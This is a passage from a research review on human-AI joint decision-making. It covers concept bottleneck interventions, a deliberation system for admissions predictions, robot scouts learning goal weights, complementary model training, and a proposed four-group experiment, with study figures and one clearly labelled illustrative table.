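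In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues tested such corrections on a model that grades knee X-rays. Supplying the true values of just two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. These values came from the dataset, not from a person looking at the X-ray. For one version of the model, the true values slightly increased the error, because its final step had learned to use concept scores that didn't correspond well to the real concepts.

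Researchers still often simulate perfect users. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises steadily as a program replaces more groups of concepts with their true values. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), automatically adjusting concept scores raised accuracy on bird species from 76.5% to 83.2%. The adjustments fixed 61% of the model's mistakes, which raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points, but they also made 10% of its correct answers wrong, which lowered accuracy by about 8 points.

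People are also often less certain than the labels in a dataset suggest. A bird's wing may be hidden, or its colour may be between brown and grey. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) introduced a set of bird pictures with soft labels for concepts, so that researchers could test how models handle corrections from people who are unsure. Its experiments suggest that training on uncertain concept labels can help models handle these corrections better.

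*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that when real people corrected a model's concept scores, they generally improved the scores. But in most cases the model's final answers were no more accurate than before, or less accurate, and they got worse as people made more corrections. The only notable improvement came when laypeople corrected an inaccurate model. The paper suggests that the models may not use the same concepts as people do to reach an answer. If so, accurate corrections can still push the model towards a wrong answer.

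Bogani (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, reports two studies with 705 people and 6,959 decisions. People could decide more accurately with a concept bottleneck model than alone or with an AI whose workings they couldn't inspect. Being able to change the model's concepts mattered more than just seeing them. The benefit appeared only when people found the task difficult, could identify the concepts easily and actively interacted with the model.

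This is some of the best evidence that input from people adds something that AI explanations don't, but the cause is unclear. Users may have improved the model's answer by giving it correct facts, or they may have learned how the model worked by changing concepts and watching the prediction change. An experiment could separate these explanations by letting some users change the concepts on a practice case but not on the case they had to decide.

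### Discussing reasons point by point

People can also explain how they weigh the facts. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system for this. To test it, they had participants predict whether a graduate school would admit an applicant, using information such as grades, test scores and recommendation letters.

The person first moves a slider for each item to show how much they think it raises or lowers the applicant's chances. The system then shows the AI's estimates next to the person's and points out large differences. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 percentage points to the chance of admission, while the person thinks they subtract 5. The person can type an argument, for example that the applicant's subject is graded unusually generously. A language model replies with relevant statistics from past applications and may challenge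 the argument.

The AI can also change its mind. The language model rates the strength of the person's argument from 0 to 1 on criteria such as evidence and logic, and the AI updates its estimate with this formula:

new estimate = [(1 − U) × AI's estimate + S × person's estimate] / (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty, also from 0 to 1, and S is the strength of the argument. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, the two estimates get equal weight and the AI's estimate moves from +13 to +4. A weaker argument would move it less. The person makes the final decision.

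In the experiment, 153 participants each judged four applicants. One group decided alone, one saw the AI's prediction with an ordinary explanation of how much each item counted, and one used the discussion system. Ma and colleagues chose difficult cases on which the AI was right 50% of the time.

| Measure | Ordinary explanation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong AI suggestions accepted | 65% | 47% |
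| Right AI suggestions rejected | 29% | 32% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The differences in accuracy and overreliance between these two groups were statistically significant. The discussion group also tended to be more accurate than the group that decided alone, but not significantly so. The experiment shows that discussion was better than an ordinary explanation, but not that people did better with the AI than without it.

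Nearly all the benefit came from people rejecting wrong suggestions, which made up half of the suggestions they saw. The benefit would shrink if the AI were right more often, and the same model was right on 80% of ordinary test cases. If people accepted right and wrong suggestions on those cases at the same rates as in the study, they would be about 65% accurate with discussion and 64% with ordinary explanations, so both groups would do better by always following the AI. However, people might behave differently on easier cases, and Ma and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to such cases.

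Discussion helped some people notice a bias in the AI. The AI raised the chances of American applicants by 11 points and lowered those of Asian applicants by 4. Of the 48 people who used the discussion system, 15 identified a bias in the AI's views, and one asked why an applicant's country mattered at all. The AI's ordinary explanations also showed these weights, but the paper doesn't give a matching count for the people who saw those explanations, so it isn't clear how much the discussion helped.

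Both groups that used the AI made a prediction before seeing its answer, so having to answer first can't explain the difference between them. But the discussion group also rated each item separately, received extra statistics, argued with the AI, saw it change its estimates, and spent far longer on each case. Any of these could have improved accuracy without the AI learning anything from people's reasons. The discussion group also moved much less towards the AI's prediction, typically closing about 9% of the gap between their first estimate and the AI's, compared with 54% in the other group. Defending an opinion may make people more attached to it, which does little harm when the AI is no better than chance.

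In *Rationalize*, Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026) propose letting people give more precise feedback than rejecting an answer. A person could mark an assumption as wrong, a source as unreliable or a consequence as missing. The system would have to state its own assumptions, sources and consequences, to make clear where it and the person disagree. This would show more clearly which human reasons changed a decision, but the paper presents only a concept and does not test it in an experiment.

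### Systems that adapt to the person

In the admissions system, the AI updates its view of one applicant. Other systems learn something about the person using them that should improve a whole series of decisions. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested one such system in a computer game where three robot scouts cross a dangerous area. The scouts have four goals: save time, explore, collect resources and investigate suspicious devices. Only the human player knows how important each goal is in the current mission.

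In each round, every scout proposes a move, and the player accepts or rejects it. The scouts use the answers to estimate how important each goal is. If a player rejects a quick route that leaves some gold behind, the estimated importance of resources goes up. The scouts also assume that the player is trying to teach them, so their estimates take into account that the player chose this combination of answers over the seven others possible for three proposals.

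Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned 135 people to see the proposals alone, with a brief explanation, or with a full explanation of what the scouts hoped to gain and what they would give up. They then compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true one, using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of goals in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The result was about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. This means the scouts ordered about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs correctly, not counting ties. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

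AI explanations therefore improved the feedback that people gave the AI, a benefit that most experiments on joint decisions don't measure. But the players gave only acceptances and rejections, not reasons. All three groups gave this feedback, so the comparison isolates the effect of the robots' explanations, not of human input. Yuan and colleagues also left the effect on game performance to future work.

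*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) addresses a problem with training an AI to make up for people's weaknesses. The AI may contradict people on cases where they feel confident, so they trust it less and ignore its help on cases where they need it.

The paper models this behaviour by assuming that people keep their own answer when they are confident and, when they are unsure, accept the AI's answer with probability r. Here r is how often the AI agrees with them on the cases they feel confident about. For example, suppose people are right on 40% of the cases they are unsure about and the AI is right on 80%. If r is 0.95, joint accuracy on those cases is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%. If r is 0.5, joint accuracy is 60%, even though the AI is just as accurate on those cases.

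Amin and colleagues therefore train two models. One learns to agree with people where they are confident, and the other learns to be right where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. The researchers tested the system on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which people often confuse.

| System | AI alone | Person and AI |
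|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Single model trained for joint performance | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, one for agreement and one for help | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People alone were 65.1% accurate. The two-model system had the best joint performance, but it was also by far the most accurate AI, so at least part of its advantage came from its own accuracy rather than better teamwork. People would have done even better by always following it. The single model trained for joint performance is better evidence that such training helps. Alone, it was less accurate than the standard model, but people working with it performed better than people working with the standard model, and better than either the person or the AI alone.

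The people in this test were simulated. Their answers and confidence came from data on real people, but they accepted advice by the same rule the researchers had used to design the training. Real people may lose or regain trust in other ways. The simulated people also gave no reasons, so the system learned where people tend to be confident or wrong, but not why.

### An experiment that would test reasons directly

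No published experiment seems to have randomly varied both whether people give reasons and whether the AI explains itself, and then measured joint accuracy. Two studies come close. The hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues varied what people knew and how much AI reasoning they saw, but nobody had to state a reason, and the AI couldn't use what only the person knew. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) varied whether people made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and whether the suggestion came with highlighted evidence, but people only chose between two options, without giving a reason.

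A direct test would need four groups that judge the same cases and see the same AI answers. The accuracy figures in this table are invented to show how to read the result.

| | AI gives only its answer | AI also explains its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives only an answer | 78% | 79% |
| Person also gives a reason | 83% | 81% |

In this example, human reasons add 5 points when the AI doesn't explain itself and 2 points when it does. AI explanations add 1 point when people give no reasons and subtract 2 points when they do. This interaction would not show up in an experiment that tested only one kind of reason. Testing for complementary performance would also require scores for people alone and the AI alone.

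Everyone should answer before seeing the AI's output, so that the groups differ in whether they give a reason, not in whether they think first. Those who give a reason should also write it at this stage, because later they might just repeat the AI's explanation, as annotators sometimes do.

Writing a reason takes time, and the extra time could improve decisions by itself. Groups that give no reasons should therefore spend as long on each case, for example by writing a neutral description of it. If human reasons still help, the benefit must come from something other than the extra time.

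Reasons could help because writing them makes people think more clearly, or because the AI learns something from them. To separate these effects, the researchers could ask everyone in some groups to write reasons but give those reasons to the AI in only half of the cases. They could also give the AI a reason that someone wrote about a different case with the same answer. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* includes a similar control, which keeps the number and frequency of concept corrections the same but breaks the link between each correction and the concept it describes.

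In some cases the person should have a relevant fact that the AI lacks, and in others both should have the same information. If giving reasons helps equally in both kinds of case, it probably works by making people think. If it helps only where the person knows more, and only when the AI receives the reasons, it probably works by passing on that knowledge.

If people's accuracy scores typically vary by 8 points around the average, the experiment would need about 220 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point average benefit from human reasons. It would need about 890 to have the same chance of detecting that AI explanations reduce that benefit by 3 points, as in the table. Ma and colleagues' experiment, with 153 people and four cases each, would have been far too small to detect that reduction even if it had included all four groups.
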